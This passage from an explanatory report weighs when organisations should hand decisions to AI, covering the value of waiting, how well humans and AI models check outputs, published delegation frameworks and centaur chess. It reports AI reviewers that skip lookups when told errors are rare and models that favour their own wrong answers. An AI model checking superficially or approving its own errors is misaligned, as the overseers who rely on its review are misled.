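where *A* and *B* are the future benefits of the two choices and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the facts and then pick the better option. The second is what they can expect if they have to pick now. The difference is never negative, but it is zero if they learn nothing that could change their choice. Any benefit lost during the wait has to be subtracted separately.

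In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, preserving a forest is worth 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. An owner who promises now to preserve it forever will therefore get 320 or 60, while one who waits for the facts can get 320 or 140.

An organisation faces a similar choice when deciding whether to adopt an AI whose ability is uncertain. Suppose the permit office would have to dismiss its clerks permanently to adopt the earlier AI, which had an 80% chance of erring in 4% of cases and a 20% chance of erring in 20%. At an error cost of 200, the AI was cheaper on average, at 14.50 per case against 24, so the office seems to have good reason to switch at once.

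But suppose the office could find out which kind of AI it has by keeping the clerks for another year while the AI decides the same cases on paper only (shadow testing). That year would cost 24 per case, ignoring the small cost of running the test. Afterwards the office would use the AI if it was good and the clerks if it was not, at an average cost of 0.8 × 8.10 + 0.2 × 24 = 11.28 per case. Waiting costs an extra 9.50 per case in the first year and saves 3.22 per case in every later year, so it lowers the total cost if the decision will last four years or more. Over ten years it saves about 195,000.

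If the office can rehire its clerks easily, it has no reason to wait. It can start using the AI now, measure its error rate, and switch back after a year if the results are bad. Over ten years, this costs about 290,000 less than committing to the AI permanently. It can therefore be worth paying to keep some clerks in practice or to have a contract with an early exit.

The value of waiting varies in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of learning more before committing came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

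The argument for waiting is stronger for AI than for many other investments, because a few months of testing can reveal a lot about an AI's accuracy. But an organisation that delays without testing may learn little about its own cases. Test results also go out of date when the model changes, so an organisation that waits for complete certainty may never decide.

### When waiting does the damage

Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover, but the damage from warming while governments wait for better information may also be permanent. A stroke patient can lose brain function while a hospital waits for a specialist to confirm the AI's finding. An organisation that always treats inaction as the safe choice will sometimes choose the more harmful option.

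The remedy is to count the harm from waiting as a cost. Waiting for a better decision is worthwhile only if

(error rate now − error rate later) × error cost > cost of the delay

Suppose a wrong treatment does a patient 100 units of harm. The AI alone would choose wrongly in 8% of cases, and a specialist who arrives half an hour later would choose wrongly in 3%. Waiting for the specialist therefore prevents 5 units of harm on average. If the half-hour delay itself does 7 units of harm on average, the hospital should act on the AI's answer, even though the specialist is more accurate and the treatment can't be undone.

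The hospital can often avoid choosing between the two by dividing the decision into steps. The AI can alert the stroke team and reserve a scanner immediately, since staff can easily cancel both. A doctor can then decide whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause dangerous bleeding and can't be taken back. Similarly, if a café's application is stuck in a queue, the permit office could let the AI issue a temporary permit and leave the permanent one to a clerk.

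## When does checking the AI's work make delegation safe?

People have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. Verifiability is how reliably and easily someone can tell whether an output is right, and it varies widely between kinds of work.

Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are the easiest to check. A program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so people only have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Software is harder to check because a test shows only that a program works on the cases tested. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites several studies in which test suites written by language models were too weak to rely on. People can check the figures in a report against the accounts if they take the time. A business strategy may need years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody sees how the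 alternative would have done. There may be no right answer for an advertising slogan, only people's opinions.

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a good checker must track the truth, take far less work than producing the answer, and stay reliable even when an AI is trained to get past it. Such checkers exist today only for areas like formal proofs, program execution and the rules of games. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes checks in creative work as approximate judgements of quality, which can raise the average standard but can't guarantee any single result. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the attempt it scored highest out of 4,096, which gave about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved.

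### How many errors does a checker have to catch?

Huang and colleagues model a person who hands a task to an AI, checks the answer, and redoes the task after finding an error. The chance of a right result is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *h*

where *a* is the AI's success rate, *d* is the chance that the checker detects an error, and *h* is the person's own success rate. In their main example the AI is right 65% of the time and the person 75%. Checking that catches half the errors gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 78%, which is better than either alone. Delegation beats the person working alone once *d* exceeds (0.75 − 0.65) / (0.35 × 0.75), or about 38%.

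In the permit office, a clerk who is right in 94% of cases would have to catch only 27% of the errors of an AI that is right in 92% to make the checked decisions as accurate as the clerk's own. But checking costs money. Suppose it costs 4 per case and catches half the errors, and the clerk redoes each rejected case for 12. If a wrong decision costs 200, checking lowers the expected cost per case from 16.10 to 13.06 for this AI, but raises it from 8.10 to 8.58 for the better AI, which is right in 96% of cases. If a wrong decision costs 2,000, checking lowers the better AI's expected cost per case from 80.10 to 46.74.

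The formula assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer, but real checkers do. A checker who rejects one out of general caution and starts again may well arrive back at it, while one who has misunderstood the case will probably replace it with a wrong answer. The table shows both possibilities for Huang and colleagues' example, with a checker who catches half the errors.

| Right answers rejected | Success if the person starts again | Success if the person puts in a wrong answer |
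|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 5% | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| 10% | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 65.1% |

In the worse case, rejecting one right answer in twenty is enough to remove the advantage over the person alone. An accurate AI leaves even less room for such mistakes, because nearly all its answers are right. The permit AI is right in 96% of cases, so a clerk who catches half its errors corrects about 1.9% of all decisions, but makes just as many wrong if they also overturn 2% of the right ones.

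Huang and colleagues' model leaves out cases where the checker changes a right answer to a wrong one, which makes detection rates hard to estimate from results. They illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts' labels in 44.7% of cases, the AI in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. From these figures they calculate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with the AI matched the labels in only one more case than the AI alone. A clinician who corrected five of the AI's errors and changed four of its right answers to wrong ones would have produced the same figures.

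### Why people can suddenly stop checking

An organisation can tell its staff to check the AI's work, but the staff decide how carefully to do it. In Huang and colleagues' example, a right answer is worth 14 points more to the worker than a wrong one, counting both the reward for success and the penalty for failure. Passing on the AI's answers unchecked lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, so the worker loses an average of 1.4 points per task (0.10 × 14). Workers who are too bad at checking for it to be worthwhile will therefore do the task by hand if they value the effort they would save at less than 1.4 points, and pass on the AI's answers unchecked if they value it at more.

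This produces abrupt switches. A worker for whom the task takes 1.3 points of effort does all of it by hand, while an almost equally skilled colleague for whom it takes 1.5 does none of it. Nobody delegates only some of the tasks, because every task in the model is alike, so if one is worth delegating, they all are. Workers who are good at checking delegate everything and check it. A slight improvement in checking ability can therefore move someone from manual work to delegation, sometimes before they check well enough for the organisation to benefit.

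The organisation has more to lose than the worker. A right answer is worth 26 points more to it than a wrong one, and only 30% of the worker's effort counts against the organisation. When the colleague whose checking takes 1.5 points of effort accepts answers without checking them, the organisation loses 2.6 points per task and saves 0.45.

A more accurate AI can lead more workers to accept its answers without checking them. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker's loss from accepting unchecked answers falls from 1.4 to 0.7 points per task. Poor checkers who value the effort saved at between 0.7 and 1.4 points then stop doing the task by hand, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. This particular loss disappears once the AI is as accurate as they are. In other versions of the model, more workers accept answers unchecked when they lack the time to do the task themselves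 or overestimate the AI, and fewer do so when the organisation rewards checking that it can observe.

A better AI sometimes warrants less checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that takes five minutes on average to find an error, if there is one. If repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 600, checking saves time on average only when the AI errs in more than 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85% of cases. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 4 minutes per case for an AI that errs in 2% of cases to about 12 minutes for one that errs in 10%.

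Either way, 0.85% of cases still go out with an error. The better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the finished work until the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. Easier checking does improve it, so an AI that gives its sources may be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate.

Underestimating the AI's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. With the AI that errs in 10% of cases, a reviewer who believes the rate is 1% saves about 12 minutes of work per case but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only 7 minutes. The figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but under any such assumption, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much checks less and misses at least as many errors.

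### How well do people check?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence conflicts with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice from patients' outcomes that an AI was faulty. They recruited physicians online for two experiments, excluded 18 who answered control questions wrongly, and analysed the results of the other 223. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as hardly sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both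 groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Because the drug raised recovery by 50 percentage points, leaving 44% of the second group untreated meant about seven fewer recoveries per 30 patients than treating them all. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

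In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians had some reason to follow the AI at first, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. In practice, doctors also have a patient's history and other evidence, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human source, and members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier study that did not stress AI. The results may therefore show how people treat labels in general. They are still evidence against relying on physicians to discover a faulty classification through experience, even with immediate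 feedback on every patient, which few real jobs offer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Participants who liked AI also corrected fewer, but Vinas and colleagues found no such effect of attitudes.

Training people to evaluate AI output may not prevent its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and for one group this advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, wrong advice lowers the accuracy of AI-trained physicians by 14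 to 18 percentage points.

People who monitor machines also become less vigilant over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work from 1997 on this decline, and a 1999 flight study in which people cross-checked less when they had automated advice. Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment on visual search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone reviewing a very accurate AI also sees few errors, so a detection rate measured on a batch full of errors will probably be higher than the rate in daily work.

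The amount of review an AI needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other. At the permit office's volume, the difference is 960 cases a year.

Reviewers may also have personal reasons not to object. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

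Some changes to how people work with the AI can reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. The AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem.

### Is checking easier than doing the work?

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it, and for some problems it clearly is. Anyone with a pencil can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from their product may take a computer years. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.

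When a question has many right answers, checking an arbitrary answer can be harder than producing a right one, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. Most people can write a true sentence about ancient Rome, but checking somebody else's may take a historian. Having many right answers doesn't always make checking hard, though. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and you can check whether a number is odd by looking at its last digit.

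Studies disagree on whether AI is better at checking work than at producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so this result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. They may still have missed most of their errors. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* mentions a study in which language models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at telling which expected results were correct. In scientific research, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) concludes that AI is better at producing outputs such as ideas and papers than at verifying them.

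Even within one job, whether checking makes delegation safe can depend on what the AI decides. If the permit AI refuses a café because its fire certificate is missing, a clerk can check this in a minute by looking for the certificate. If the AI approves the café, the clerk has to make sure that the café breaks no rule, which may take as long as deciding the case from scratch.

Checking becomes harder still when the AI knows more than its reviewer. If the clerk, who is right in 94% of cases, decides every case again and overrules an AI that is right in 96% whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 94%, however carefully the clerk works. When a decision has only two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If the clerk's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI is right in about 60% of their disagreements, so the clerk needs further evidence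 before overruling it.

Looking for evidence does not always help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge GPT-4's answers to questions outside their expertise, after telling them that it was usually but not always right. Participants who researched the answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In another of their studies, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but brought no overall benefit. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments in which people had supervised AI successfully. They found that this success probably came partly from people knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

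A weaker reviewer can still check a stronger AI if the work comes in a form that makes errors visible. A proof checker only tests whether each step follows formal rules, but it can reject a faulty proof from a far more capable system. Outside mathematics, an organisation can ask the AI to quote the rule and the document behind each claim, so that a reviewer only has to compare the claim with the quoted text.

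### AI systems as checkers

AI reviewers don't get tired and cost little, but they help only if they catch the first AI's errors. A reviewer that fails on the same cases as the first AI adds little, as the earlier calculation with two permit AIs showed.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model used as a judge therefore approved errors it would have made itself and overrated models less accurate than itself.

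Those models are now old, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it produced that answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six showed this bias, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general.

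Having a different model check the work helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the best second model found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% when the original model checked its own work. But when another model reviewed computer code, only 36% of the second model's warnings were correct, compared with 47% for the model that wrote the code. Someone has to separate the real problems from the false alarms, or fixing the false alarms will damage correct work.

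Giving the checker new evidence may matter more than using a different model to check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewing code without a description of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can find its own errors if it compares several attempts, looks up a source for one disputed claim, or works through a list of checks written by people.

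AI reviewers can also trust too much. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, some with a wrong figure planted in them, and let it look up each figure in the companies' filings. It almost always checked either everything or nothing, depending on the error rate stated in its instructions. With errors in 30% of the briefs, none got through when the instructions gave the true rate. When the instructions instead put the rate at 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. Whenever a lookup did expose a wrong figure, the model corrected it.

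The permit office could therefore require its AI reviewer to look up every applicant in the business register, regardless of the first AI's track record. To test the review, the office can plant errors among real decisions and count how many the reviewer catches and how many correct decisions it rejects. Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, so the office should also test the reviewer on mistakes found through appeals.

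## What rules have been proposed for combining these criteria?

Few organisations know their error rates and error costs as exactly as the permit office does. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed rules that use rough ratings, such as "high" or "low" consequence, to choose an arrangement. These rules use much the same criteria as the earlier sections, but differ in which ones they include and how they combine them.

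### What people want to hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed 992 people in the United States about 100 tasks, from brushing their teeth to deciding on airstrikes. Each person rated a single task for its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. About half imagined doing the task themselves and also rated their motivation. The others imagined asking a qualified person to do it. Everyone then chose between no AI, a person leading with the AI's help, an AI leading with a person's help, and full automation.

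Respondents most often wanted a person to lead and the AI to help. On average, they did not prefer full automation for any task. Their preferences correlated most strongly with trust. For trust in the AI's ability, the correlation was 0.52 among people who imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 among the others. Respondents wanted less AI in tasks that call for social skills or creativity. Risk correlated only weakly with their preferences, and none of these correlations was significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons.

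That is a little surprising, since the later frameworks all treat the stakes as central. But Lubars and Tan's survey recorded opinions and did not measure how well people or machines did any of the tasks. Only four or five people rated each task in each version, and they often disagreed. The answers also predate today's language models.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) used two Claude models to rate, from 0 to 3, how much of each occupational task the AI agents of October 2026 could carry out. A high rating doesn't show how serious an error would be or whether anyone would notice it.

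### Three frameworks from 2026

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect who gets it: verifiability, reversibility, complexity, criticality (how serious a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources needed, legal and other constraints, the amount of sensitive background information involved, and how subjective the judgment of success is.

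In one proposed design, whoever assigns the work first splits it into parts small enough for someone to check precisely. They then estimate the success rate, cost and time for each person or AI system that could do a part, and choose the one with the best balance of the three. The design does not combine the eleven criteria into a score. An AI can have standing permission for routine work that has low stakes and is easy to reverse. In areas such as healthcare, it gets access only for the task at hand, where appropriate after a person approves. The proposal is not supported by any experiment.

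Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers something more definite, a table in which a project team can look up the answer. (HAIF stands for Human–AI Integration Framework.) The team rates each task on four inputs:

- Structure: how clearly the team can define the inputs and the expected result.
- Verifiability: how feasible it is to check the output.
- Consequence: low for internal errors that people can correct, medium for external errors of moderate cost, and high for legal, financial, safety or reputational harm.
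- Demonstrated capability: how well the AI has done on this type of task, from "unproven" through "emerging" and "established" to "mature".

The result is one of four tiers. In Tier 1, a person does the work with the AI's support. In Tier 2, the AI does it and a person reviews everything before it goes out. In Tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards, and in Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, with occasional audits. "AI-restricted" means the team uses no AI.

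| Structure, verifiability, capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
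| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

Bara has not tested the framework in the field, and the table has no row for seven of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability. One of the missing combinations is a well-structured, easily checked task on which the AI has an emerging record, which must be common.

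An unproven AI can also remain shut out of high-consequence work. It is not allowed to take part, and under Bara's rules its capability rating rises only with evidence from lower tiers. The team would need another source of evidence, such as shadow testing.

Bara illustrates the framework with an invented software team, whose choices depart from the table for three of six tasks. The team puts its software tests in Tier 3, although the table puts well-structured tasks with the same ratings in Tier 4. It is also more lenient than the table with the user documentation and a script that changes live data. A team may depart from the tiers because they are only defaults, but the reasons given for these choices are the same ratings that the table uses.

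Ghanem, writing about software security, uses five criteria: consequence, reversibility, verifiability, time-criticality (whether a competent person has time to review the action) and adversarial exposure (whether an attacker could influence what the AI sees). Under Ghanem's rules, an AI may act entirely alone if its errors do little harm and can be undone quickly, an independent check exists, and attackers can't influence what it sees. If the consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, a person approves each action, provided there is time to review it. If there is no good check and the stakes or the exposure are high, the AI only advises. The article reports no new experiment.

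Ghanem's five criteria do not include the AI's track record, which is one of Bara's four inputs. Bara's table does not include attackers or time pressure, so it does not help with an attack that the AI must block within seconds.

### Rules that governments use

Canadian federal departments have to score an automated decision system before they put it into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage of those points that a system scores determines which of four impact levels it falls under. In the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions often have brief, reversible effects, and Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual ones. That version allows a system to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II but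 requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The directive took effect in April 2019, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the Canadian government's GCWiki. It is therefore the only one of these rules that has been used for years, though use alone can't show that its levels assign decisions to whoever makes fewer mistakes.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the risk factors include how much error the field tolerates, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, its autonomy and the complexity of the task.

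### Three decisions under each rule

Suppose an organisation is considering AI for three tasks: writing software tests, approving permits that people can appeal, and deleting a live database. The AI's record is mature for tests, established for permits and only emerging for live databases. Writing tests is well structured and easy to check, and the other two tasks are medium in both respects. The table shows roughly what each rule would recommend.

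| Rule | Software tests | Permit with appeals | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | AI, with standing permission | AI for the parts someone can check, a person for the rest | A person confirms the deletion |
| Bara | Tier 4: AI alone within limits | Tier 2: a person reviews each decision | AI-restricted: a person without AI |
| Ghanem | AI alone | A person approves each permit | A person approves the deletion |
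| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Not covered | AI may decide, at Level I or II | Not covered |

Canada's directive doesn't cover two of the three because it applies only to administrative decisions about clients, such as people who apply for a service. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that these decisions remain within its scope even when an officer makes the final decision. The survey by Lubars and Tan is also of little help because its list has no programming task, and its closest match to the permit is deciding who gets a bank loan.

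The rules lead to the same decisions in easy cases. The AI can write tests with little supervision, but a person stays involved in deleting the database. IMDA likewise gives deleting a database as an example of a step that needs human approval even when the agent otherwise works alone.

Even the software tests are a slightly less clear case than they seem, because test suites written by AI can be too weak, as the previous section described, and a weak suite still runs without errors. If a team rates verifiability as medium for this reason, Bara's table has no row that combines that rating with a mature AI.

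The rules differ on the permit: Canada's would probably let the AI decide, while Bara's has a clerk review every case. With the AI that errs in 4% of cases and the clerk who catches half of its errors, reviewing and redoing cases adds 4.24 per case and lowers the error rate from 4% to 2.12%. Review therefore saves money only if an error costs more than 4.24 / 0.0188, or about 226. The AI should decide alone if an error costs 200, but review is slightly cheaper if an error costs 245, as it did with the appeals window. In either case, choosing the wrong one of these two rules costs the office less than 5,000 a year, while having clerks decide everything would cost over 150,000 more than the better option.

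Ghanem's criteria apply to single actions, so a team can rate refusals and approvals separately instead of rating "permit decisions" as one task. As earlier sections showed, a refusal because of a missing certificate is easier to check than an approval, and applicants are more likely to appeal it. An applicant may also have forged a document to get an approval. The AI could therefore issue refusals for missing certificates within limits that a person sets, while a clerk approves the permits.

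### Is reversibility a separate criterion?

Tomašev and colleagues, Ghanem and IMDA list reversibility as a separate criterion. Bara makes it part of consequence, which counts as low only if the error can be corrected. Canada's questionnaire includes it in its impact score.

How serious an action's consequences are doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, varied consequence and reversibility independently in its tasks. One task was to send an email to a professor, which the student can't take back but which will rarely do lasting damage. Deleting a live database, by contrast, can be a serious error that is easy to repair if there is a good backup.

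Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". An expected-cost calculation already includes reversibility in the effective cost of an error. If a team rates the consequence of a wrong permit as low because it can be appealed, and then gives the permit extra credit for being reversible, it counts the appeals twice.

A separate criterion still has the practical advantage of drawing attention to something the team can change. If a hosting company adds a reliable 48-hour undo, a team using Ghanem's rule has an obvious rating to update, while a team using Bara's has to remember to lower the consequence rating, perhaps from high to medium, which would move a mature AI from Tier 2 to Tier 3. A separate rating also reflects benefits that the average harm from an error leaves out, such as the chance to learn from early mistakes and change course.

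### What if the person makes more mistakes?

Bara's table does not account for the person's accuracy. It shifts work from AI towards people as the consequences become more serious, whether or not the available people do it better.

This can be expensive. Suppose the permit office has no appeals, so every error costs 2,000. It rates its work as medium in structure and verifiability and high in consequence, and its AI as established. The table gives Tier 1, in which the clerk decides with the AI's support. If the clerk's error rate with that support is still 6%, each case costs 132.10. A case would cost 80.10 if the AI decided alone and 46.74 if the clerk reviewed the AI's decisions. Tier 1 costs about 850,000 a year more than review, and would match it only if the AI's support cut the clerk's error rate to about 1.7%.

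Canada's directive has the same weakness at Levels III and IV, where a person decides even if the AI is more accurate. The procedure that Tomašev and colleagues propose avoids this weakness, at least in principle, because it compares the expected success rates of people and AI systems.

Bara considers the case where an AI is better than its reviewer, and argues that the reviewer only has to verify the output, which is generally easier than producing it. Where nobody can verify the output, Bara argues that the team needs automated checks rather than human review that is only for show. However, verifying is not always easier, as the previous section showed, and this argument doesn't help in Tier 1, where the clerk makes the decision.

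A better defence of leaving high-consequence decisions to people is that high consequence stands in for uncertainty and accountability, which are both hard to rate. As the error cost rises, the AI's break-even error rate approaches the clerk's, and at an error cost of 20,000 the margin is only 0.06 percentage points. The office therefore has to know the AI's error rate more exactly when the stakes are higher, and is less likely to know it that well. A record built on ordinary cases may also contain none of the rare ones that end in disaster. Leaving high-consequence decisions to people is a reasonable rule of thumb for a team without good figures.

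This rule is less reasonable once the AI has a long record on the same kind of case. Bara's table already has a rating for demonstrated capability, so some of the uncertainty is counted twice. The narrow margin also applies to the clerk, whose error rate the office may never have measured.

For accountability, Bara's framework gives every AI output a named human owner in all four tiers. In the higher tiers the owner doesn't have to review each output, so someone can be accountable for the permits without deciding them. Tomašev and colleagues warn against assigning accountability to a person who has no real control over the outcome and is there only to take the blame.

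The simplest fix would be to add a fifth input, the available person's error rate on the same kind of case. If the office doesn't know that rate, it is worth finding out before the office sends that person its most important decisions.

### Tables or calculations?

A table is quick to use, and Bara estimates that a small team needs about 30 minutes to classify two weeks of tasks. Tomašev and colleagues note that deciding who should do a small, predictable task can take more effort than the task is worth. A table also doesn't require anyone to quantify the harm from an error, and it lets a colleague see later why a task got its tier.

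A points system is convenient, but its weights are fixed in advance and may not suit the case. In Canada's questionnaire, the questions about data are worth up to 55 points, those about impact 52 and the one about the type of decision 8. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision type would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be at Level II and could decide without a person. A real system that harmful would almost certainly score points in other areas too, but the example shows a general problem with adding points. An expected loss is calculated by multiplying the error rate by the loss from an error. Adding points instead can give a frequent trivial error and a rare disastrous one similar scores, even when their expected losses are very different.

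Small differences in a rating can also have large effects. A Canadian system with 95 points (56%) is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat deducts 15% of the system's points. This leaves about 81 points (48%) and moves the system to Level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision.

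In Bara's table, the assignment can also depend on how a team interprets "high". A wrong refusal has legal and financial effects on the applicant, so a team could defend rating the permit as medium or high in consequence. With appeals, a medium rating leads to review at 9.53 per case and a high rating leads to a clerk's decision at 26.80, a difference of about 173,000 a year.

The Canadian questionnaire and Bara's table treat ignorance in opposite ways. A Canadian department that doesn't know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score, so missing information can make a system look safer. The department has to complete the questionnaire again before launch, which should fill some of the gaps. Bara's table gives an unproven AI the most cautious treatment. The expected-cost rule averages over the error rates the AI might have, so it does neither.

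A calculation needs figures that the organisation may have to guess, and it can make those guesses look like measurements. It also tends to leave out whatever has no price. Often, though, it is enough to know the break-even point, such as the figure of 226, above which review saves more than it costs.

Calculation is worthwhile for decisions that come in large numbers, such as 10,000 permits a year, while a table is enough for occasional ones, such as approving release notes. Calculation can also help with rare decisions when a mistake would cost far more than a check. Nobody knows how often an AI agent deletes the wrong database, but suppose a wrong deletion costs 1 million, and having a person check each deletion request costs 1 and stops half of the wrong ones. The check then pays for itself if more than two in a million requests are wrong.

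## Do human-AI teams do better than the AI alone?

The rules in the previous section mostly add a person when the stakes are high. This improves accuracy only if the person and the AI together make more correct decisions than the AI would alone. Two large reviews cover about 160 experiments that tested this, and in both, the average team did worse than its better member alone.

### Centaur chess

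Chess players were the first to test human-AI teams on a large scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. From 1998 some of the world's best players met in León, Spain, for games in which each could consult a chess program, or engine. Later, players could use computers without limit in "freestyle" chess. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, with $132,000 in prizes according to Ozymandias (2019), who writes on a forum for centaur chess.

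In the first tournament, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers got past the entrants that relied mainly on a computer, but an outsider called ZackS won, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs with several ordinary computers. Kasparov, quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a machine less well.

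*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of moves rather than tournament results, because a few lucky games can decide a tournament. It uses Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to evaluate play in all eight freestyle tournaments and in games that engines played against each other in the same years. The sample contains 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines, so if the two groups were equally good, each would fill about half of any list of the best performances. Freestyle entrants filled 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move. On lists ranked by the average size of a player's errors, they filled slightly less than half.

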